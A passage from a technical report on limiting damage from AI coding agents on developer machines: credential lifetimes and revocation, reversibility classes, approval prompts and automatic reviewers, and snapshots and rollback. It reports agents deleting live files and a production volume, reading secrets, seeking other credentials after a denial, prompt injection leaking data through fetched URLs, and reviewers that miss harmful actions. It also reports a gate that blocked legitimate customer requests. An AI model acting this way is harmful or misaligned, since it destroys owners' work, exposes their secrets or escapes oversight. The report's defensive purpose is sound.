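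After a user signs out of AWS, connected applications lose access when they next try to refresh, typically within 30 minutes. AWS lets role credentials keep working until they expire, up to 12 hours later, so that long-running commands don't end unexpectedly. If the example company had chosen the 12-hour maximum, the credential issued at 11:29 would have worked until 23:29.

Administrators can still cut off role credentials by changing what the role may do. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that denies every credential issued before a chosen moment, allowing about 30 seconds for the change to spread. The rule also locks out everyone else using the role, and they may lose unsaved work. Administrators can't add such a rule to roles that the sign-on service creates. For those roles, the company needs an organization-wide policy that denies all actions to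 a named user, and AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* describes it as something to prepare before an incident.

The order of the steps matters too. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* tells the administrator to add the user to the deny policy, remove the user's role assignments, delete the sign-on session and only then disable the user. If the user is disabled while a session is still open, that session can continue to assume new roles, and the administrator can no longer delete it from the console. The deny policy then has to stay in place for at least 12 hours, or any role credentials that haven't expired will start working again.

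Griggs also points out two gaps. The policy doesn't cover the organization's management account, which needs its own policy. A thief who switches to another role under a new session name can also escape a rule that looks for the original identifier, unless the company has set up an identity field that persists across roles.

A small company like the one in the example may have none of this ready. The developer can then revoke the session at 11:30 and still have to wait until 12:29 for the last role credential to expire.

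### Keeping the parent out of reach

The most dependable remedy is to sign in somewhere the agent can't read. AWS lets developers copy temporary credentials from its web portal. If a developer pastes one into the agent's container, the container holds the role credential but not its parent credential. The exposure then lasts the 38 minutes shown in the table above, provided the role can't create other credentials. The developer has to repeat this every hour, so for longer tasks a program outside the container, such as a credential broker, is a better way to supply each new credential.

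The skills.sh skill *signing-in-to-aws*, a set of instructions that users can install in an agent, makes login more convenient by telling the agent to ask permission and then run the login command itself in the user's shell. This is safer than pasting a static key into a chat, but it puts the parent credential in the agent's environment.

Another option is to require a physical touch. Google Cloud recommends hardware security keys that need one, mainly to defend against phishing. An agent can't touch a key, so it can't start a new sign-on session alone. But most services require the touch only at sign-on, and the agent can then use the session for the rest of the day. Requiring a touch for every renewal or every use gives more protection, as with an SSH key stored on a hardware device. However, someone who taps the key 20 times a day will probably also tap it for a request they didn't make.

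A service can also bind a token to a key on the device, so that the token is no longer a bearer token. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one method:

1. The client creates a key pair and proves to the issuer that it holds the private key.
2. The issuer ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With each request, the client sends the token and a new signature over the web address, the request method, the time and a hash of the token.
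4. The server refuses the request if the signature is wrong or comes from a different key.

Mutual TLS does much the same by tying the token to a certificate that the client presents when it opens the connection. Device-bound sessions apply the idea to browser cookies by requiring the browser to sign a challenge each time the site renews a short-lived cookie.

If the private key can't leave the device, a stolen token is useless by itself. But Fett and colleagues warn that hostile code running in the client can keep requesting signatures while the client is online. It can also prepare signatures with future timestamps and send them elsewhere, unless each signature must include an unpredictable value that the server recently supplied. An unsandboxed agent running under the user's account is often in the same position as that code, so binding doesn't prevent it from using the token on the same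 machine.

On the example laptop, binding the sign-on session to hardware would still cut the window for misuse from 138 minutes to 28 (09:12 to 09:40), assuming the agent left no process or prepared signatures behind. A role credential issued at 09:39 could be used on another machine, since role credentials are not bound, but it would expire at 10:39, before anyone noticed the problem.

AWS's *Login credentials provider* describes the newer login command, whose 15-minute credentials renew automatically for up to 12 hours using a refresh token in the home folder. Renewal uses DPoP, which binds the refresh token to a private key, but the library code that AWS publishes writes that key into the same file as the token. An agent that reads the file has what it needs to renew the credentials from another computer. DPoP would still protect a refresh token that leaked without the key.

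### What short lifetimes cost

A credential that expires during a task can stop the task. Ogawa's Python program failed 15 minutes after login because an outdated library lacked the function that signs the DPoP proof, which renewal required. A developer will probably look up the error and upgrade the library, as Ogawa did, but an agent may look for another credential. "Permission denied" was among the errors that most often led to meltdowns in the tests by Jha and colleagues, and the PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch. Nobody seems to have measured how agents respond to expired credentials, but these cases are a good reason to make the lifetime longer than the task or to arrange renewal outside the agent's boundary. For most owners, a reliable one-hour credential is probably safer than a 15-minute one that sometimes fails to renew.

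Short credential lifetimes also make work depend on the issuing service. If the sign-on service goes down, people can keep working only until their current credentials expire. Companies often keep an emergency credential for such outages. It is usually static because it has to work when the issuer is down. It should be stored offline, away from any machine that runs an agent.

Older software is a smaller obstacle. AWS's login command doesn't work directly with the older developer kits for Java and JavaScript, but the command-line tool can pass credentials to them as a workaround.

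Some services accept only static keys, and we assume the payment key on the example laptop belongs to one of them. The database might accept temporary logins, but four services share its current password, and moving them all would take a planned rotation. Both secrets stay exposed from the 09:12 read until someone revokes them.

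## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Even an agent with a narrow boundary and short-lived credentials needs some access to do its work, so the owner has to decide which actions it may take without asking. One rule is to let the agent act freely when someone could restore the earlier state exactly, and to require a person's approval otherwise. In principle, this interrupts the owner less often than asking about every action, and only when a mistake couldn't be fully undone. In practice, how well it works depends on how accurately actions are labeled as reversible or not and how carefully people read the prompts.

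### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the rule, sorting tool calls into five classes. The laptop examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example on a developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | List the files in the project |
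| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a source file after the harness has copied it |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Rent a cloud server for a test, then shut it down and pay for the hour |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Revoke the database password that four services share |
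| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for the effect | Never without explicit approval | Publish a package that contains customer data |

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
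3. No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

A private file with a saved copy usually meets all three conditions. A push to a public repository fails the third, even if the developer deletes it a minute later. The PocketOS deletion failed the second because only Railway could restore the data, and it failed the third once rental customers started arriving.

Waghmare and Sufi's software looks up each call in a registry of known tools and assigns the class of its worst effect. Unknown tools get R4. Rules about a call's arguments can lower the class for narrow, recognized forms. An owner can also move an action down to R1 by arranging for a copy before each call. If the copy fails, the original class applies, which for a file edit is R4. Arranging for a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. As released, the software asks for approval for actions classed R2 or higher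 and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's existing rules. It doesn't make the copies or carry out the recovery.

The software assigned the expected class in all 738 checks of its argument rules. The expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right. Nine small tests on real files and a PostgreSQL database also had the expected effects, but they covered only two families of rules.

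### How far to trust the labels

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It puts 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. Of the 203 tools outside R0, more than half are irreversible (R4) and only 15% are restorable (R1). Most of the tools that a rule would let run freely by exempting R0 and R1 only read data. These are shares of tools rather than calls, and a coding agent may call one file editor hundreds of times for every message it sends.

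MCP tools can already carry labels called annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches the outside world. The tool's developer supplies these hints, so the standard requires programs to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. If the developer omits them, the tool is presumed to make destructive changes and reach the outside world.

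Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes to compare the two systems. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that reach outside became R4. The rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints (24.5%), the resulting class differed from the registry's. It was stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. Under the hint-based classes, 20 tools that need approval under the registry would run without it, and 41 that the registry lets run would need approval. Ten of those 20 had a read-only hint, although the registry rates them irreversible.

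No combination of the four hints can express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools got a different label. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports a proposal for three more hints, covering reversible effects, access to private data and the ability to send data out. These would help describe a tool more fully, but they would still be claims made by its developer.

The registry isn't a reliable standard either. Its authors call its labels drafts and used AI to write and audit them. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, matching the registry on 75 (50.7%), rating 67 higher and six lower. Sufi approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of those ratings, so this was not an independent check. At least one suggestion wrongly rated a browser search tool R0, even though the tool has an option that writes to a file.

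The disagreement was greatest in R1, the class that matters most for this rule. The sample included all 31 R1 tools, and Sufi kept one in R1 and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. If the stricter ratings are right, very few tools are restorable without extra setup, and an owner who wants the agent to make changes freely has to arrange saved copies first.

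### What the rule would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi next applied the rule to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in what the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers counted where each rule would have paused for approval, without rerunning any agents. Attacks succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs with planted instructions, and the researchers could tie 29 of those to a particular action.

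| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call, since an agent can put stolen text into the address it requests. All 11 extra catches came from one of the benchmark's simulated workplaces, built around a chat service, and all depend on treating web fetches this way. Without that treatment, the total falls back to 18. The gain over a plain read/write rule therefore came from tracking possible disclosure, and none of it came from distinguishing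 restorable writes from irreversible ones.

The rule did not meaningfully reduce interruptions either. It would have paused about 1.57 times per harmless run, about the same as the read/write rule. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause, compared with 118 under the read/write rule. Saving copies removed just one pause from the harmless runs because few of the recorded actions were edits to private files. It would probably remove many more for a coding agent, which spends much of its time editing files, but this replay can't show how many.

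### Undo commands that leave damage behind

In the same paper's controlled experiments on local test data, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it too. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original bytes but also erased the later edit in 4 of 4 test files. A three-way merge, which compares both the agent's version and the current version with the saved original, removed the agent's change and kept the later one in 4 of 4 cases when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

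The registry puts a commit (a recorded version of the project) in the version-control program Git in R1, because a "soft reset" command undoes it. This worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files, the branch and the list of changes ready to commit, but not Git's record that a merge was under way. If a colleague had committed in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

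The database tests had a similar problem. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table removed that row too. The database then matched its starting state, so a check against that state would have passed. In another test, the database's rollback command did nothing because the tool had already made its update permanent. Restoring saved values worked better, provided the recovery first checked that nobody had changed the row since.

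Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

Most of these results rest on two to four test cases each, which is enough to show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. An undo command alone therefore doesn't make an action reversible. The owner also needs the right saved state, permission to restore it, a recovery route that someone has tried, and a check for later work that restoring would overwrite. Actions also become harder to undo over time. If the agent on the example laptop edits a file at 09:20 and nobody notices a problem until 11:00, the developer may have added 100 minutes of good work to the same file.

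### Searching for an undo before acting

A fixed class can't reflect the state of the system at the moment of the call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take that state into account by looking for a way back before each call:

1. A person records in advance how each tool's effects relate to other tools. One tool may exactly reverse another, reverse it under some condition, or compensate for it at a loss. Other effects are permanent or external.
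2. Before a call that changes something, POLAR checks these relations against the current data and tries to assemble a sequence of actions that would undo it.
3. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores w, the author's confidence in the relation. A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss). Permanent and external effects score 0.
4. The sequence scores as low as its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

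For example, if cancelling a booking has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and POLAR allows the booking. With a loss of 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR refuses it. POLAR never tests the undo sequence, so a pass shows only that the action can be undone in theory.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 pairings of model and domain. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but the strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on those tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 in retail. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for.

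The airline gain may have nothing to do with the search. In a separate test on one model, a version with no usable undo relations, which refused nearly every change, gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The simplest explanation is that weak models make many wrong changes, so blocking changes helps regardless of how they are chosen. Reward also measures whether the agent completed the task, so these figures don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

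Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to whole tasks. They divide actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that allow compensation and those that allow neither. The reversibility ratio of a task is

ratio = (available tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) ÷ (all available tools).

Their experiments concern users who change their minds partway through a task, which raises much the same problem as a mistake by the agent. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, the researchers compared ways of responding. Rolling back to just before the first conflicting action gave an average quality of 3.07 out of 5, and restarting the whole task gave 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. The restart discarded an average of 11.41 completed steps per run, compared with 0.78 for the rollback.

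After a partial rollback, quality was 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 and 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. Quality also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew about the change from the start, so part of the decline probably reflects harder tasks rather than the effect of undoing actions.

One weakness of the ratio as a safety measure is that it counts every tool equally. An agent with 19 tools for reading and one for deleting storage volumes scores 0.95. The ratio also depends on how actions are classified. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat a message to outsiders as irreversible. A more useful lesson is that an agent should edit and test first and publish last, because no later planning can recover from an irreversible action that turns out to be wrong.

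### Harm, context and reading

A reversible action can still do harm. An agent that breaks a configuration file can take a service down for an hour, and restoring the file doesn't undo the outage. Waghmare and Sufi accept this and present their classes as an addition to severity ratings and access limits. It is also a mistake to treat every irreversible action as harmful, because much irreversible work is what the user asked for, and POLAR's retail results show the downside of refusing it. R4 is best treated as a reason to get clear consent, which a specific request can already provide.

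Labels that depend on context are a bigger problem on a workstation, because a coding agent's main tool is the shell. A registry can list a tool that deletes volumes, but the PocketOS agent sent its deletion as an ordinary web request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for cleaning and rebuilding a project. No label on that command can be right in every folder, because each folder defines "clean" differently. In one folder the command deletes temporary build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its history.

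The Caper system saves the state of the agent's container, turns off outbound network access and runs the command while recording file changes, reads of credentials and attempted connections. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If it approves, the container keeps the new state. Otherwise, Caper restores the old one and tells the agent why.

On 102 tasks where a requested tool secretly destroyed a file, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. Without the report, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8%, and asking it to predict the effects didn't reduce that figure. Observing effects therefore seems to address the context problem well for local changes. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

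Caper can't preview an effect on someone else's server. For the PocketOS request, the preview would have shown the reviewing model the text of the command and an attempted connection, but not the deletion of the volume. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against an attacker who knew about it, such as one whose code does nothing harmful until the preview is over.

Reading poses a different problem because it changes nothing and so falls into R0, even when it exposes credentials. On the example laptop, the agent's reads at 09:12 exposed four credentials, but the basic classes would not have required approval for them. The session guard would have acted only later, when the agent tried to contact an unlisted address. An owner can and should raise the class of reads that touch credential files, but this requires a list of those files, and an owner who has one can use it to put the files out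 of the agent's reach.

### Who answers the prompt

Every version of the rule sends some actions to a person for approval, and people usually approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

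The newer post describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Owners may well be more careful, since the testers had nothing of their own at stake, but the lack of stakes doesn't easily explain why refusals declined over a session.

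Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Among reviewers of agent-written code whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% became more lenient, according to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026).

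Deciding the categories in advance doesn't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that attempted seven actions nobody had requested. People who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of these. Another group first set a rule of allow, ask or never for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The study was small and doesn't establish why the group that set rules was more lenient, but a class with the policy "ask" closely resembles those rules.

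The main alternative is an automatic reviewer, such as the second model in Claude Code's auto mode. Auto mode has been the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since at least 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode already resembles a reversibility rule. Edits inside the project skip the reviewer because the user can check them through version control. The reviewer is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

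This reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's experiment. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The reviewer did slightly worse on real cases. According to the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

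These figures come from the company that sells the product. In tests by Wu and colleagues, auto mode left harm in 14.8% of 682 tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval. In the tasks with a hidden destructive tool, auto mode left harm in 62.7%. They used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the results may not apply to the version Anthropic ships. They do suggest that a model or person who reviews only the conversation and the command will miss much of what a script does.

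An automatic reviewer is probably better than a tired human for most commands. People should still review the few decisions where their attention is most valuable, and Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand. How the agent asks for approval may also matter. The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but people evidently read the plans. If an agent lists its irreversible steps in a plan and leaves them until the end, the owner can read one plan carefully instead of clicking through dozens of prompts.

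### The rule on the example laptop

Several actions change class once the details of the example laptop come into view.

| Action | Class from the tool alone | Class on this laptop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | R4 | R1 | Git and the harness both hold earlier copies |
| Edit the .env file | R4 | R1 only while the harness keeps its copy | The file isn't in the repository |
| Read the .env file | R0 | At least R3 | It exposes two live secrets, which someone would have to rotate |
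| Fetch a web page after that | R0 | R4 unless the site is on the approved list | The address could carry a secret |
| Change a row in the production database | R4 | R4 | Four services may act on the new value before anyone restores the old one |

With these classes in force, the developer would have seen a prompt at 09:12, when the agent asked to read the .env file. The request would have looked reasonable after a failed database connection, and the developer would quite likely have approved it. If the file held only test credentials, reading it would be close to R0 again and would not trigger a prompt.

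## Snapshots and rollback for files, repositories and sessions

Most of an agent's changes are reversible only if someone has already saved the earlier state. A workstation can save it in several ways, from version control to backups on another machine. None captures everything, and an agent can easily damage or bypass the two that developers use most, Git and the harness's own checkpoints.

### What each kind of copy misses

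When a developer commits, Git stores the contents of every tracked file in a hidden folder named .git inside the project. Returning to that commit restores those files. Git has no copy of files that nobody has added, or of files the project tells it to ignore, which usually include the .env file, local databases and downloaded data. It also lacks most edits made since the last commit, and an agent can overwrite those edits with Git's own "hard reset" command. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, the blogger yurukusa counts three such reports from unrelated users on Windows and macOS between 25 April and 8 May 2026.

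Committing before each session closes much of this gap. Git normally keeps orphaned commits, which no branch points to, for about a month, so committed work lost in a bad reset can often be recovered. Rewriting the history can remove that protection. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which an agent must scrub leaked credentials from a repository and also rescue teammates' work that survives only in orphaned commits. If the agent scrubs first, it destroys the work permanently.

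Claude Code saves a copy of a file, called a checkpoint, before editing it. The user can later rewind the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints don't cover files changed by shell commands, so they can't restore a folder that the agent deletes with a command or script. This is a serious gap because large deletions usually go through the shell.

A copy-on-write snapshot covers a whole file system, including ignored files and whatever the shell has changed:

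1. The snapshot records which disk blocks make up each file, without copying them.
2. When a program changes a file, the file system writes the new data to free blocks and leaves the old ones alone.
3. When a program deletes a file, its name disappears, but its blocks stay in place as long as a snapshot refers to them.
4. To restore, the owner copies files out of the snapshot or returns the whole file system to it.

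ZFS, Btrfs and Apple's APFS work this way, and Windows shadow copies have much the same effect because they save old blocks before overwriting them. Snapshots kept on the same disk as the data are lost if that disk fails or is stolen. An agent with administrator rights can also delete them, which is a good reason not to give its account those rights.

A disposable overlay keeps the agent's changes out of the real project. The owner makes the project read-only and places an empty writable layer over it, and the agent sees one ordinary folder. New and edited files go into the writable layer, and a deletion only adds a marker there that hides the original. When the agent finishes, the owner reviews the layer and merges or discards it. The review is the weak point, since installing one library can add thousands of files, and someone who approves prompts without reading them will probably merge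 changes without reading them too. A Git worktree (a second working folder for the same repository) offers less protection because both folders share one .git store.

A virtual machine snapshot can save the entire disk and sometimes the memory. Restoring it also removes software, settings and scheduled jobs that the agent added. But a project folder shared from the host isn't on the virtual disk, so the snapshot leaves out the files the owner probably cares about most.

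A backup on another machine survives the loss of the workstation if nothing on the workstation can delete it. PocketOS's backups were stored in the volume that the agent deleted. To prevent this, the backup server can log in to the workstation and collect the files, so that the workstation holds no login for the server. Alternatively, the workstation can use a credential that can add new versions but can't remove old ones until a retention period ends. A remote Git repository protects only what the developer has pushed, and the GitHub token on the example laptop might let an agent overwrite that too, unless the repository has rules against it.

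### Frequency, storage and restore time

Suppose a script deletes a project in 103 seconds on a machine that takes hourly snapshots. The latest snapshot is up to 60 minutes old when the deletion starts, so the developer loses at most about an hour of work, and half an hour on average. In general, if snapshots are S minutes apart, the average loss is S/2 minutes of work.

There is about a 3% chance (103 seconds out of 3,600) that a snapshot occurs during the deletion. That snapshot will lack some of the files, and the developer has to restore those from the previous one. The previous snapshot is almost exactly an hour old, so the limit still holds.

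The snapshots also have to last until someone notices the damage. If only the last 24 hourly snapshots are kept, a data file that an agent silently corrupts on Friday evening cannot be restored from them on Monday. Keeping hourly snapshots for a day and daily ones for a month solves this with about 54 snapshots, compared with 720 for a month of hourly ones.

The table gives rough estimates for a developer with 40 GB of working files. They are based on a connection of 100 megabits per second and eight-hour days in which people and programs overwrite or delete up to 0.5 GB an hour.

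| Copies | Average work lost | Most work lost | Extra space, at most | Time to restore everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot every 5 minutes, kept for one working day | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 GB | Seconds to minutes |
| Hourly snapshot, kept for four weeks | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 80 GB | Seconds to minutes |
| Nightly backup on another machine, kept for four weeks | 4 hours | 8 hours | 120 GB, on the other machine | About 53 minutes |

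Snapshots use space mainly because they are kept for a long time, not because they are taken often. It is therefore sensible to combine frequent local snapshots, kept briefly, with a slower backup elsewhere that is kept for much longer. Restore time matters more as the amount of data grows. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files in a project and losing 700 GB from across the drive. Downloading that much at the same speed would take more than 15 hours.

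Mass deletions can also lead to the loss of snapshots, because deleted files keep occupying the disk while a snapshot refers to them, and some systems discard old snapshots when space runs short. Apple's Time Machine, for example, keeps its local snapshots for about a day but removes them sooner if space is low.

### The deletion of 48,000 files

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed a developer's account of such a deletion, from a Reddit post that is no longer online. The developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analyzing historical stock-option data, working in a copy called the mirror and leaving the live files alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten of the eleven repair tasks went well, and the last was to rebuild the mirror.

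Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest description of what went wrong. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project, and the script followed them and deleted what it found there.

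Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The agent did not report that it had broken something until after the script had finished. At that speed, a person watching the screen would hardly have caught the problem any sooner.

The script also reached the .git folder. InternetUA reports that Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, and the developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, but the mechanism is believable because deletion scripts that follow links are an old problem.

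The mirror was itself a safety measure, and it failed because it wasn't a full copy. The other mechanisms would have done as follows:

| Mechanism | Would it have saved the live files? |
|---|---|
| Local Git history | No, since the script deleted the stored contents |
| Claude Code's checkpoints | No, since a script made the changes |
| Overlay over the mirror folder only | No, since the junctions led out of it |
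| Overlay over the live project as well | Yes, by discarding the upper layer |
| Hourly disk snapshots | Yes, apart from up to an hour of work |
| Remote repository, pushed daily | Only the committed files, up to a day old |
| Nightly backup on another machine | Yes, apart from up to a day of work |

Software that recovers deleted files is a poor substitute for any of these. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes another Claude Code deletion, which ran for four minutes on a solid-state drive. The operating system sends such drives a list of blocks that are no longer in use, and the drive may then erase them. In this case, recovery tools could still list the file names, but the data came back as zeros.

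### The lost television edit

The other widely reported deletion of that autumn probably didn't involve an agent. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had wiped the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. According to Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, the claim was that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited material, and hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, notes that the newspaper's sources were unnamed.

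TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the investigation found no AI was involved. The broadcaster has reasons to prefer a mundane explanation, but an investigation with a stated result is better evidence than anonymous sources. This case therefore shouldn't count as an example of agent misbehavior.

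It is still a good example of failed recovery, because recovery depends little on who deleted the files. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. Nobody has explained publicly how the backup failed.

A separate copy of the edit, tested in advance, would probably have saved most of the work. Editing programs usually store the cuts in a project file that is tiny compared with the footage it points to, so even hourly copies would have taken up little space. Testing a backup means restoring files from it, because a backup job can show as successful for months while copying the wrong folder. Once a month, an owner can restore a few folders to a spare location, open the files and note how long the restore took.

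### Restoring the agent along with its files

Restoring the disk leaves one record out of date: the agent's context, meaning the prompt with all the earlier messages and tool results. If the context still describes the files as they were before the restore, the agent will act on false information. AgentRewind restores both together:

1. Before each model response, it saves the context and the state of the workspace folder.
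2. If the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list of summaries and writes a note about what it has learned.
3. AgentRewind stops the run, restores the files and the context from that checkpoint, and adds the note.
4. The agent continues from there.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered checklist. With GPT-5.4, the agent completed 87.8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it simply carried on after each failure. They also took 50 failed runs and gave each method an identical copy. AgentRewind rescued 30% of them and carrying on rescued 8%. Removing one part at a time gave the most useful result for anyone who rewinds a session by hand:

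| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding. A Claude Code user creates the same mismatch by rewinding only the conversation, or by rewinding both after a shell command has changed files the checkpoint doesn't cover. Pairing a conversation rewind with a file-system snapshot from the same moment is safer.

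The gain of nearly 26 points is probably larger than most users would see. The researchers built the benchmark themselves around tasks in which routine operations are destructive, and after each failed attempt the agent learned which requirement it had missed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing public benchmark, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing without rewinding.

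Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, object that AgentRewind mostly relies on the agent to ask for a rewind and doesn't check whether its notes remain true afterwards. In their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, a reviewing model examines the run when the agent asks and also on a schedule. The number of steps until the next scheduled review is

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min),

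where ρ is the reviewer's rating of urgency from 0 to 1. With limits of 5 and 25 steps and an urgency of 0.75, the next review comes after 10 steps. If the reviewer decides to roll back, a second step finds the part of the run that caused the failure and picks the latest checkpoint there that is free of the problem. The notes that survive may contain facts about the environment and the history of earlier attempts, but no claims about the current state. A note that a configuration file now exists, for instance, would be false after the rollback. Average success rose by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible policy in their framework is at least as good as the best under simpler rollback methods, but this doesn't guarantee that the reviewing model will find it.

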